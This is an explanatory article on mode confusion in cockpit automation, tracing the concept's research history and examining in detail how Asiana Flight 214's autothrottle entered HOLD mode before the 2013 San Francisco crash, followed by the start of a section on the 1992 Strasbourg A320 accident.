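# Mode Confusion and Automation Surprises: How Operators Lose Track of What an Automated System Is Doing

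## What is an autopilot mode, and what is mode confusion?

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode an automated system is in, or about how that mode behaves. The term comes mainly from aviation. An airliner's autopilot can fly the aircraft in many ways, called modes, and a pilot who is wrong about the mode will expect the aircraft to do something other than what it does. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1980s, when airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replaced most of the dials and a computer could follow the whole flight plan. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) cites four then-recent airline accidents that involved mode problems, all in highly automated aircraft.

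A mode is a state in which a system pursues a particular goal by particular rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. For example, the "a" key types "a" or "A" depending on whether Caps Lock is on, which the typist may have forgotten. An autopilot has many more modes, and some of them change without any action by the pilot.

### The parts of an automated cockpit

The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The elevator, which pitches the nose up or down, matters most for mode confusion. A separate system, the autothrottle, moves the thrust levers (Airbus calls its version autothrust). Pilots can use either system without the other.

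A third device, the flight director, works out steering commands and shows them as guidance bars on the main flight display for a pilot flying by hand to follow. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, an early NASA paper on human factors in cockpit automation, Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote that the flight director relieves the pilot of complex information processing but leaves the pilot's hands on the controls.

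All three need targets for speed, altitude and heading, which come from either the mode control panel or the flight management system. The mode control panel is a strip of knobs and buttons. The pilot dials in target values and presses a button to choose how the aircraft should reach them. The flight management system is a computer that holds the route. The pilot types the flight plan into it on a keypad with a small screen, and the route appears as a line on the navigation display. The computer then picks targets and modes for each leg, taking fuel and arrival time into account. *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) calls the system's two main settings, lateral navigation (LNAV) and vertical navigation (VNAV), "mega-modes" because each one selects other modes automatically.

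These parts are less separate than the list suggests. According to Smartcockpit's *Boeing 737 Systems Review*, the pilot of a Boeing 737 operates the autothrottle and autopilot from the mode control panel and the flight management computer from its own keypad unit, but the computer supplies speeds to both the autothrottle and the autopilot, and thrust limits to the autothrottle.

The flight mode annunciator, a row of short text labels across the top of the main flight display, shows what the system is doing. It has separate columns for thrust, roll (turning) and pitch, and pilots cannot set anything on it. SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024) explains that training programs teach pilots to press a button and then check the annunciator to see that the system has responded as they intended. The button press alone is poor evidence of the current mode, since the system may have refused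 the selection or later changed to another mode. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024), requires manufacturers to show the current mode, any armed modes, and the transitions between them. Under its rule, manufacturers cannot use the position of a selector switch as an indication of mode.

### Active and armed modes

An active mode is controlling the aircraft now. An armed mode is waiting, and becomes active when its conditions come true.

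A pilot nearing the destination on a fixed heading presses the approach button, which arms the mode that follows the localizer, a radio beam lined up with the runway. The aircraft keeps its heading until it meets the beam, then turns to follow it, perhaps minutes after the pilot last touched the panel. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to meet the rule, recommends that the annunciator clearly show both what the system is doing and what it will do.

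The display shows most of this information through color and position. Garmin's manual *Flight Director Modes* describes equipment that shows armed modes in white and active modes in green. When an armed mode becomes active, its label moves to the active field and appears in reversed colors for ten seconds. After that, the label turns ordinary green, and a pilot who missed the change sees no sign that the label is new.

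Some armed modes have no label. For example, the mode that levels the aircraft at its selected altitude is often armed at all times, in which case the FAA does not ask manufacturers to display its armed status.

### One climb, from selection to level-off

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 12,000 feet and 290 knots, with autopilot and autothrottle on, and a controller clears it to climb to 20,000 feet. The pilot will use a level-change mode, which Boeing labels FLCH on some aircraft and LVL CHG on others.

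The pilot first turns the altitude knob to 20,000 feet. The aircraft stays level, because setting a new target does not command a climb. When the pilot then presses the level-change button, the autothrottle stops regulating speed and advances the engines to climb thrust. At the same time, the autopilot starts regulating speed with the elevator, raising the nose if the aircraft gets too fast and lowering it if it gets too slow. The pilot has not chosen a rate of climb, so the aircraft climbs at whatever rate the available thrust allows at 290 knots.

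A little below 20,000 feet, the altitude capture mode becomes active. The elevator must now level off the aircraft and can no longer control speed, so the autothrottle resumes controlling it. Once the aircraft is level, altitude hold replaces altitude capture.

| Moment | Pitch mode (elevator) | Thrust mode (autothrottle) | What holds the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 12,000 feet | Altitude hold | Speed | Thrust |
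| New altitude dialed in | Altitude hold | Speed | Thrust |
| Level change pressed | Level change | Climb thrust | Pitch |
| Nearing 20,000 feet | Altitude capture | Speed | Thrust |
| Level at 20,000 feet | Altitude hold | Speed | Thrust |

The pilot touched the panel twice. After the second touch, the pitch mode changed twice more and the thrust mode once more, with no further input.

The swap in the last column comes from the physics. During a climb or descent, pilots or automation must regulate the aircraft's speed and vertical path using the elevator and the engines. Each control can regulate either speed or path, but only one at a time. The FAA advises that pilots should not be able to select speed control through the elevator and the autothrottle at once, because the two would work against each other. It is also possible for neither to control speed, which is much more dangerous. On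 Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, the autothrottle had gone into a mode called HOLD. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the autothrottle does not control airspeed in that mode.

So a pilot has to work out whether anything is holding the speed. On a Boeing 777, if the thrust column reads SPD, the autothrottle is holding it. Otherwise, the pilot must check the pitch column for a label such as FLCH SPD or VNAV SPD, and then check that the autopilot is on, because with the autopilot off those labels describe guidance that a human may or may not be following. "SPD" would correctly appear in the pitch column during the climb described above, and in the thrust column after level-off.

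### Why there are so many modes

Early autopilots did little more than hold an altitude or a heading. A modern flight guidance system typically has more than 20 modes. Aerofly, a maker of flight simulators, lists 20 active mode labels for the Boeing 747-400, with four for thrust, eight for roll and eight for pitch. Because one mode of each type is active at any moment, Degani and colleagues describe the system's status as a vector, a list with one entry for each subsystem. The 747-400's labels give 256 possible lists (4 × 8 × 8). Many of these can never occur, since an aircraft can't, for example, climb while following a runway centerline on the ground. But a pilot still has to read three entries and combine them to know what the aircraft will do.

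Manufacturers built cockpit automation in layers over decades, without planning it as a whole. Sherry and Donnelly describe stability and engine control coming first, then the autopilot and autothrottle, and then flight management. They count four functions that a pilot can switch on or off separately: LNAV, VNAV, autopilot and autothrottle. That makes 16 combinations of engaged functions, not counting the modes each function can be in. Sherry and Donnelly found no single display that shows the whole configuration. The information is spread across the panel's buttons and the annunciator's labels and colors, and some of the labels are ambiguous.

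Each addition had a sensible reason, and saving fuel was one of the strongest. Wiener and Curry cited an analysis of a large US airline in which a 3% fuel saving could raise profits by 23%, and automation could plausibly save that much by flying more efficient climbs and descents. Another reason was flexibility. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five methods by which pilots of one automated aircraft could change altitude, each suited to different circumstances. They also suspected commercial pressure, because manufacturers sell to airlines that want different things. As a result, pilots have to know how each method works, when to use it, how to switch smoothly between methods, and which one is active. They have to do much of this thinking during the busiest minutes of a flight.

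### When the system changes mode by itself

An indirect mode change is one that the operator did not directly command. It can be triggered by the system's own logic, outside conditions, or a side effect of some other input. Every pilot expects some indirect changes, such as the level-off at 20,000 feet, but others are unexpected.

Vertical speed mode provides a good example. Here the pilot selects a rate of climb and the autopilot holds it with the elevator, which leaves speed to the autothrottle. That works for as long as the engines have thrust to spare. The limit follows from conservation of energy:

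(T − D) × V / W = climb rate + (V / g) × (rate of change of speed)

T is thrust, D drag, V true airspeed, W weight and g the acceleration of gravity. The left side is the power left over after drag, per unit of weight, which the aircraft can use to climb or to accelerate. Suppose the engines at full climb thrust can sustain 1,500 feet a minute at a steady 290 knots, and the pilot has selected 2,500. The elevator holds the climb at 2,500, and the aircraft makes up the missing 1,000 feet a minute by losing speed, nearly 40 knots in the first minute. The excess power also shrinks with altitude, because engines produce less thrust in thin air, so a rate the aircraft could easily sustain at 15,000 feet can become unsustainable at 30,000 without any change in the settings.

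On older aircraft, the autopilot could keep raising the nose until the wing stalled. In 1979, an Aeromexico DC-10 with 311 people on board entered a prolonged stall buffet during its climb and landed in Miami with parts of both outboard elevators missing. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 232857* reproduces the official probable cause, which was that the crew failed to follow standard climb procedures and to monitor their instruments adequately. According to a summary of the investigation in the pilots' forum thread *An old chestnut, use of VS in climb?*, the autopilot was in vertical speed mode and kept increasing the angle of the wing to the airflow to hold the selected climb rate as available thrust fell. Boldmethod's *How A Citation Jet Stalled And Rolled Inverted From An Autopilot Configuration* describes a similar stall in a business jet, whose pilot was looking at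 a portable electronic device during a vertical-speed climb and did not notice the airspeed falling.

Regulators concluded that they could not rely on pilots to catch this by watching the airspeed, so newer designs must include some protection. The FAA accepts systems that alert the crew and either take over control of speed, disconnect, or carry on in the same mode. A system that takes over typically abandons the selected climb rate and uses the elevator to hold a safe speed, much as in a level change. The FAA calls this switch a mode reversion.

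The reversion prevents a stall, but the aircraft is no longer doing what the pilot asked. A crew that misses the change still believes the aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute, and may have planned to cross a waypoint at an altitude it will no longer reach in time.

Side effects of a pilot's own input are harder to foresee. Sarter and Woods describe an Airbus mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle, the elevator holds the speed, and the system ignores altitude limits programmed into the flight plan. A pilot could enter it in at least three ways. Two involved pulling a knob. The third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within about 200 feet of its previous target and the altitude capture mode was already active. At any other time, dialing in a lower altitude only changed a number. That route into OPEN DESCENT contributed to the crash of an Airbus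 A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The FAA now singles out altitude capture as a mode that manufacturers should display, because a pilot's actions in those few seconds may have different effects on the airplane.

### Error, confusion, awareness and surprise

People in the field often use "mode" and "mode confusion" loosely, but an example can help distinguish them. On some aircraft, pilots enter a vertical speed and a flight path angle through the same display, and the active mode determines whether the system treats the number as a speed or an angle. Sarter and Woods note that 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost alike on that display, though nobody would confuse them when speaking aloud.

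Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode an automated system is in. For example, a pilot on approach at 140 knots wants to descend at 2.5 degrees and believes the panel is in angle mode, but it is in vertical speed mode. The pilot enters the number, and the aircraft begins to descend at 2,500 feet a minute, about four times as fast as a 2.5-degree path requires at that speed. Entering the number was a mode error, which is an action (or a failure to act) that would have been right in the mode the operator believed was active. When the crew notices the ground coming up too quickly, they experience an automation surprise, in which automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. The pilot lacked mode awareness throughout, meaning knowledge of which modes are active, what they are doing and what they will do next.

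Mode confusion, mode errors and automation surprises do not always occur together. A pilot can be confused about a mode for an hour without making an error if nothing in that hour depends on it. A faulty sensor can produce an automation surprise for a crew that understood every mode correctly. A pilot can also read the mode annunciator correctly and still be confused. Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what the next transition will bring. A pilot who knows that vertical speed mode is active, but forgets that it will sacrifice airspeed to hold the selected rate, is confused about how the mode behaves.

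Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, reported that crews generally discover they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft flies through an altitude where it should have leveled off, or passes the point where it should have started down, rather than from the displays. By then they have lost some of the time for recovery. In their view, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model (a working picture of how the system behaves) has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing.

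### From word processors to airliners

The idea of mode error predates research on glass cockpits and came from work on simpler devices. In the 1980s, psychologists such as Donald Norman studied people using word processors and other computerized devices in which the same command could do different things in different modes. These devices did nothing until the user acted, so a mode error had to be something the user did.

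In 1980, the cockpit researchers Wiener and Curry raised questions that the term "mode confusion" later came to cover, though they did not use the term themselves. They asked whether an automatic system that is about to change its configuration should simply inform the operator or wait for the operator to agree, and whether it should give the reason. In one incident they collected, an aircraft leveled off automatically with its throttles at idle and slowed almost to a stall before the crew noticed. The report was too brief to explain why, and Wiener and Curry asked whether the autothrottle was in use or the crew merely expected it to be. Their first design guideline for automated control was that the system's operation should be easy for operators to interpret.

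Earl Wiener then spent three years studying crews who flew the Boeing 757 at two US airlines. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported that the pilots generally liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage a flight. Wiener liked to sum up cockpit conversation in three questions: What is it doing? Why is it doing that? What will it do next? "What's it doing now?" became part of pilots' folklore and, according to FlightGlobal, was reputed to be the most common remark between pilots in a glass cockpit. The question suggests that the automation does things the pilots have not directly commanded.

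Sarter and Woods, then at Ohio State University, examined this difference. They published a study of pilots' accounts of automation surprises in 1992, then ran a simulator experiment. In a 1993 report and a 1995 journal version, they argued that the old concept of mode error was too narrow for systems that can change mode on their own. They added a question to Wiener's three: how in the world did we get into that mode?

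Under their extension, a pilot who supervises an automated climb can also make a mistake by doing nothing, if the system has moved to a mode in which someone needs to step in. Because an aircraft can carry out long sequences without further input, a wrong setting may also go unnoticed for a long time before it has any visible effect. To avoid these problems, the pilot has to keep track of the automation as well as the flight itself. Sarter and Woods called this ability mode awareness, and they included both knowing the system's current state and anticipating what it would do.

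Regulators have since adopted much of this vocabulary. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) amended the US rules on speed protection, alerts and the basic display of modes for new designs and significant changes to existing ones. Thailand's civil aviation authority used the term "mode awareness" in the title of its advice to airlines, *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects* (2023). The main tool for mode awareness is still the row of text labels at the top of the flight display, but the FAA concedes in its 2014 circular that experience in service has shown such labels may not be enough to make a crew notice a mode change, especially a busy crew.

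## What did the autothrottle do on Asiana Flight 214, and why did nobody notice?

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The autothrottle was switched on and had no fault, but the pilot flying had unintentionally put it into HOLD, a mode in which it does not move the thrust levers. The engines then stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft slowed from 169 knots to 109, well below the selected approach speed of 137.

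The three pilots in the cockpit survived, and each told investigators that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and held that speed. Cox, the NTSB investigator responsible for the operational side of the accident, wrote in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014) that the automation "worked exactly as designed" and that the crew misunderstood it.

### The approach

The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flight hours but was new to the 777. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), he had flown it for 33.5 hours with instructors, following radio beams to the runway on every approach. That day the glideslope, the beam that gives vertical guidance, was out of service. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer watched from a seat behind them.

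The trouble began about 14 miles from the runway, while the aircraft was descending in FLCH SPD, the 777's level-change mode, with the elevator holding the speed. A controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots. When the pilot flying selected the lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, and the descent rate fell from 900 feet a minute to 300. The aircraft drifted above the 3-degree path to the runway. The pilot switched to vertical speed mode and selected a descent of 1,000 feet a minute, which was not enough to get back to the path. He briefly increased it to 1,500, then went back to 1,000 too soon.

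Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was still 400 feet too high and had to slow down. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later started from the same point in a simulator and could not stabilize the approach by an altitude of 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's maximum descent rates. When they started at the correct height and the same speed, they managed it consistently.

The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction, as quoted in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*. The last speed and height before thrust increased come from Cox. Values marked "about" at 11:26:33 and 11:26:43 are interpolated between recorded points.

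| Time | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | What the crew did | Pitch mode / thrust mode | What they believed or noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:23:17 | 4,800 | 215 | Accepted the instruction to slow to 180 knots | FLCH SPD / HOLD | The pilot flying was slow to see the descent flattening |
| 11:24:51 | 3,500 | 188 | Called for the landing gear | V/S / SPD | Pilot monitoring: "this seems a little high" |
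| 11:26:26 | 1,550 | 172 | Pilot flying selected FLCH SPD, with 3,000 feet as the target altitude | FLCH SPD / THR | The aircraft would descend faster |
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 | 169 | Pilot flying disconnected the autopilot; pilot monitoring set flaps 30 | FLCH SPD (guidance only) / THR | The autothrottle would hold the speed in any pitch mode |
| 11:26:33 | About 1,400 | About 167 | Pilot flying pulled the thrust levers to idle | FLCH SPD (guidance only) / HOLD | The autothrottle would take over again when he let go |
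| 11:26:43 | About 1,200 | About 161 | Left flight director off, right one still on | FLCH SPD (guidance only) / HOLD | Both had been off for a moment |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | Called for the landing checklist | FLCH SPD (guidance only) / HOLD | Nothing prompted them to abandon the landing |
| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | Pilot flying was raising the nose | FLCH SPD (guidance only) / HOLD | Pilot monitoring: perhaps the autothrottle was not working |
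| 11:27:43 | 86 | 109 | Pilot monitoring pushed the thrust levers forward | FLCH SPD (guidance only) / HOLD, then THR | The speed was too low |
| 11:27:50 | Seawall | 106 | | | |

At 11:26:26, the pilot flying selected FLCH SPD, a mode that takes an aircraft toward its target altitude. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that target to 3,000 feet, the height to which the aircraft would climb if the crew abandoned the landing. Because the target was 1,450 feet above the aircraft, the thrust levers moved forward and the nose came up. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, William Bramble of the NTSB said the pilot had apparently forgotten the 3,000-foot setting. The pilot told investigators that he had considered pressing the FLCH SPD button but could not recall whether he did.

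The pilot flying responded quickly to the unwanted climb by disconnecting the autopilot, pulling the thrust levers to idle and pushing the nose down. These actions made sense because the plane was too high, but pulling the levers back overrode the autothrottle, which was in FLCH SPD mode, and this put it into HOLD. With the autopilot also off, no automatic system was controlling speed through either the engines or the elevator. The flight director on the other pilot's display was still calculating the pitch that would hold 137 knots, but the pilot flying had removed the guidance bars from his own display.

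### HOLD and its exceptions

In HOLD, the autothrottle cuts power to the motors that move the thrust levers, so the levers stay where a pilot puts them. Cox explains that Boeing wanted to give pilots more control and flexibility. On older models, a pilot had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust thrust briefly.

The autothrottle also enters HOLD by itself during a level-change descent, when the levers reach idle. This is safe as long as the autopilot is controlling the speed with the elevator. Flight 214's autothrottle had been in HOLD earlier in the approach, at 6,300 feet, and left it automatically when the pilot selected vertical speed mode. The crew had therefore flown with HOLD on the display a few minutes before without a problem, but the second time a pilot had to control the speed.

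The NTSB listed five ways out of HOLD on the accident aircraft:

- The aircraft reaches its target altitude.
- The pilot selects a new pitch or thrust mode.
- The pilot turns off the autothrottle's arm switches.
- The pilot pushes the thrust past its limit.
- The autopilot and both flight directors are off.

The aircraft could not reach its target altitude, because it was already below it and descending. But the pilots nearly reset the autothrottle with the flight director switches. Asiana pilots had an informal practice on visual approaches of turning both flight directors off and then turning the pilot monitoring's back on. If both switches had been off together, even briefly, the autothrottle would have gone into speed mode and held 137 knots. Both pilots said afterward that they had followed the practice, but the recorder showed that the right-hand switch never moved. NTSB's *Operational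 Factors*, a set of slides for the board's public meeting, notes that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle, so a pilot could have used the practice for years without knowing that it affected the autothrottle.

The 777 also had a safeguard against low speed, which pilots call the autothrottle "wake-up." It engages an armed but inactive autothrottle when the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second. With flaps at 30, the threshold was 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots on this flight. The aircraft slowed below 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact. According to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, Cox told the board that a working wake-up would likely have added thrust at about that point and might have prevented the accident. The NTSB's tests suggest he was right,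 since abandoning the landing and climbing 11 seconds before impact would probably have kept the aircraft clear of the ground. The pilot monitoring did not push the levers forward until about 7 seconds before impact.

The wake-up did not work because an autothrottle in HOLD is already engaged, even though its motors have no power. In the pilots' forum thread *777 FLCH getting stall protection*, punkalouver (2019) quoted the manual for older 777s, which lists FLCH SPD as a separate exception. Flight 214 therefore met two of the conditions in which the wake-up was unavailable.

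### Why nobody noticed

The crew had several chances to catch the problem, and they missed each one for a somewhat different reason.

The pilot flying misunderstood the autothrottle. He told investigators that it would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and that it would resume after a manual override. He thought it did not matter whether he had pressed the FLCH button, because he was flying by hand. He also expected the system to apply full go-around thrust at minimum airspeed, as a protection does on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain before moving to the 777. He told investigators that he was not confident in his understanding of the 777's automation and needed to study more.

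Some Asiana instructors did not understand the autothrottle's behavior either. Investigators described the situation to instructors at the airline and asked what the autothrottle would do. One predicted that it would stay in speed mode and push the levers forward again once the pilot let go. Another did not know. Two correctly said that it would go into HOLD and stay there until the pilot selected another pitch mode. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana crews in the simulator since 2006 had learned only in 2012, from an update to Boeing's manual, that HOLD had no low-speed protection. Asiana's chief 777 pilot knew this but said the training curriculum left it out.

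One instructor had encountered the exception several times and told his students, including the pilot flying, about it. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt wrote that this instructor had called it an "anomaly," though Boeing had designed the system to behave that way. Asiana's simulator training demonstrated the wake-up without showing that HOLD could prevent it, so pilots may have left the session trusting the protection more than before.

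The crew also missed the label. When HOLD became active, the word appeared at the top of each pilot's main display, and a green box surrounded it for ten seconds. During that time, the pilots exchanged callouts about the flight director and the speed, and the pilot flying set 137 knots and asked for the flight director to be turned off. The word stayed on the display until after the pilot monitoring pushed the levers forward, but none of the three pilots remembered seeing the change. The NTSB called this unsurprising, given research on how often pilots miss unexpected mode changes. Even a pilot who read HOLD correctly could have felt safe if he believed that the autothrottle would resume by itself.

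Asiana's procedures required pilots to announce the modes they selected so that the other pilot could check them. This procedure had worked two and a half minutes earlier, when the pilot monitoring called out "V/S" as vertical speed mode came on. This time, the pilot flying said nothing when he selected FLCH SPD, so the pilot monitoring had no particular reason to look for a new mode. He was probably concentrating on the flaps, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). He had been waiting for the aircraft to slow below the 170-knot limit for flaps 30, and he set them three seconds after the mode change.

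After that, the crew could still have saved the aircraft by watching the airspeed. But at 500 feet, where Asiana's rules required a stable approach, the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots and only slightly above the correct path. It was still slowing, and it was descending too steeply to stay on the path. The engines were at 24% of their maximum fan speed instead of about 56%, and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Five seconds later, the pilot monitoring said "on glide path sir."

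The pilot flying was soon watching the lights beside the runway, which show more red as an aircraft gets lower. He remembered thinking that four red lights would mean failing his flight and being embarrassed. He raised the nose to avoid going low, which slowed the aircraft further because the engines were at idle. Nobody added thrust until 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots.

The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A pilot who wrongly believes the autothrottle is holding the speed expects it to stay correct, and so has less reason to check it. The airline encouraged reliance on automation with a policy of using as much of it as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until about 1,000 feet. The flight took more than ten hours, and the two pilots had rested in the cabin for about five of them while a relief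 crew flew. The NTSB concluded that fatigue "likely degraded their performance," but its effect is harder to assess because the recorders cannot show whether fatigue caused a particular lapse.

Finally, the crew waited too long to go around. They should have done so at 500 feet because of the descent rate and the idle engines. The NTSB noted that crews across the industry continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, so continuing was normal, though wrong. At about 200 feet, the pilot monitoring saw 120 knots and thought that the autothrottle might not be working. This was the automation surprise, and it came roughly a minute after the mode change that caused it. He took about 12 more seconds to push the thrust levers forward. He said "it's low," and the pilot flying replied "yeah," but neither mentioned speed until the last eight seconds. The instructor was in command but the trainee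 was flying, and the NTSB attributed the delay to surprise, nonstandard communication and confusion about roles.

Mode confusion explains how the aircraft lost its automatic speed control, but not why three pilots let the speed drop on a sunny day with the runway in view. Cox found this harder to explain. He thought the crew would have landed safely if they had set normal approach thrust at 500 feet, even without understanding what the autothrottle was doing.

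### Asiana, Boeing and the regulators

The NTSB named four probable causes, all of them concerning the crew: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed inadequately, and were late to go around. It then listed five contributing factors:

- The autothrottle and autopilot were complex, and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made mode error more likely.
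- The crew did not follow standard practice in communicating about and coordinating their use of these systems.
- The pilot flying had not had enough training in visual approaches.
- The instructor supervised him inadequately.
- The crew was tired.

Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault for losing airspeed but also blamed the aircraft. It said the plane gave "inadequate" warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed, and asked for an audible low-speed alert early enough for a safe go-around, AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reported. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the airline also argued that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to protect them, and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain speed after a pilot put it in HOLD.

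Boeing replied that "numerous cues," both visual and tactile, had alerted the crew, AIN reported. The company defended HOLD as part of a design principle that leaves the pilots ultimately in charge. Boeing strongly disputed the NTSB's finding that the system's complexity was a contributing factor, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

Certification authorities had raised the issue before the accident. In 2010, an FAA test pilot was flying a Boeing 787, which has essentially the same autothrottle logic as the 777, when he selected a level change and then had to maneuver to avoid traffic. The autothrottle went into HOLD and the speed began to fall. He had 500 hours in the 777 and expected the wake-up to work. He let the speed fall for a while to see what would happen, then added thrust himself. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) raised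 a similar concern after flying the 787 in 2011. It noted that the rules did not require the wake-up, but warned that pilots could see a protection with exceptions as inconsistent, and that such inconsistency had contributed strongly to past accidents.

Boeing responded by adding clearer guidance to the 787's manuals, but Sumwalt complained that "nothing was done" for the 777. In his partial dissent, which Albright reproduces, he said the head of 777 training at a very large airline had told him that the exception was "not well understood at all" by pilots before the accident. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, he argued at the board's meeting that a pilot could piece the logic together from the documentation, but that it was not clear anywhere.

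The test pilot's experience supports part of each side's case. An expert who was not tired or struggling with a high approach held the same false belief as the Asiana crew, so poor training at one airline cannot be the whole explanation. But he noticed the falling speed and dealt with it, as Boeing says a pilot should. Boeing's argument about cues is stronger for the last 28 seconds, when the instruments showed the aircraft was too slow, than for the 42 seconds before that. During those 42 seconds, the speed was above the target, as it should be on an aircraft that is slowing to land, and the levers were at idle, where the pilot had put them. The word HOLD was the clearest sign that the autothrottle would not stop the slowdown at 137 knots.

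### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, many of them about evacuation and firefighting. *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB's letter to the FAA, contains 15, seven of them about automation. Four of the seven were for better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. A fifth was for an expert panel on how to teach pilots about automated systems. The other two, A-14-42 and A-14-43, were about design.

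The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to reinforce mode callouts, supervise new instructors and provide for more manual flying. It also asked for guidance telling 777 pilots to turn off both flight directors after disconnecting the autopilot on a visual approach, if they were not following the flight directors, which would also put the autothrottle in speed mode. Changes to the aircraft are easier to trace than what Asiana and the FAA did about training.

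A-14-42 asked the FAA to hold a special design review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed, and to use the results to help manufacturers make cockpit automation more intuitive. It is unclear whether the FAA held that review, but Boeing did change the 777. According to the newer manual text that punkalouver quoted in 2019, if the speed drops into the amber band (a caution range on the airspeed scale) during a level change, the autothrottle leaves HOLD and adds thrust, adding more the further the speed falls into the band. With that logic, Flight 214's engines would have started to speed up before the crew noticed the problem.

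According to FlightGlobal, Boeing developed a software version called 17B in response to the Asiana crash. It was meant to protect crews who did not add thrust, but it introduced a new fault. On a later flight, a 777 pilot began a go-around by pushing the throttles forward from idle. The autothrottle should have disconnected, but it pulled the throttles back to idle, and the aircraft became too slow.

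Boeing corrected this in version 17C, and the FAA made the update mandatory in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024). The order covers an estimated 353 US aircraft and also addresses a fault in the wing anti-ice system. One reason the FAA gave was that "insufficient low-speed protection exists in the 777 fleet." Boeing asked the agency to remove that wording, arguing that version 17C dealt with other matters. The FAA refused because it had never required airlines to install the earlier version that added the protection.

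Airlines have 36 months from April 23, 2024, to comply, so some 777s could legally fly with the old logic until April 2027, almost 14 years after the crash. The delay is partly due to cost. About 100 US aircraft may need new computers because the old ones cannot run the new software, and the parts could cost up to $762,500 per aircraft. One cargo airline objected that operators should not have to replace hardware to fix a software problem.

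In recommendation A-14-43, the NTSB asked for requirements for a "low energy" alert that would account for height and engine response as well as speed. The 777's existing low-speed alert was meant for cruise, where a slow aircraft has plenty of height. On Flight 214 it sounded 11 seconds before impact, at 114 knots and 124 feet. Diving to get back to 137 knots would have taken about 250 feet, even ignoring drag. The engines also needed time to speed up, and about four seconds after the pilot monitoring pushed the thrust levers forward, they had reached only 50% of maximum fan speed.

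In January 2018, the FAA gave this task to the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, an advisory group of specialists from industry, pilot unions, NASA and regulators. In *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), the group unanimously recommended that new airliners have a timely low-energy alert for landing, alone or combined with automatic protection, whether or not the autopilot is on. It pointed out that under existing rules, the first alert a manufacturer must provide in such a situation could be the stall warning. On Flight 214, that warning came less than four seconds before impact.

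Their proposal would apply only to new designs and major changes to existing ones, so airlines would not have to retrofit the 777s already flying. The FAA's advisory committee accepted the report unanimously in March 2021. In December 2025, the FAA's page for the *Low Energy Alerting Final Report* (2021) still listed the recommendation as open.

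## In what other ways have crews been surprised by their automation?

The Asiana crew knew that the autothrottle was on but misunderstood what it would do. Other crews have lost track of their automation by entering a number in what was probably the wrong mode, by working against a mode that one of them had switched on by accident, and by relying on a device that had lost its sensor. The Boeing 737 MAX is a borderline case of mode confusion, because its pilots faced a function that nobody had told them about.

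### A descent angle or a descent rate: Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway at Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at approach speed, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute.

On some aircraft, including the A320, vertical speed and flight path angle shared a knob and a small window. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet a minute. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33" and a 3.3-degree descent as "-3.3". Small letters in the window showed the mode, but the digits were three times as large.

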